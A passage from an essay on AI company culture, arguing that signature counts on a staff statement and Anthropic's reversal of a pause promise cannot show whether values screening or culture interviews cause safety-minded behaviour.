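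Adding more companies wouldn't help much. Anthropic came first in the count of staff who signed the July statement, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. Even if ranking the three by how strictly they screen for values gave the same order, a random ranking would match one time in six. Anthropic also has founders who left a rival partly over safety, a chief executive who publicly calls for a slower pace and the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' ratings of safety frameworks. Any of these could explain why more of its staff signed.

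Comparing Anthropic with its own past has a similar problem. The company had a culture interview both when it promised to pause and when it dropped the promise, so the interview's existence can't explain the change. But in between, most of the staff arrived, competition grew fiercer, the company became far richer and its leaders may have changed their minds about what a pause would achieve. All of this happened within about three years, and the company made the decision only once, so it's hard to tell which change mattered.
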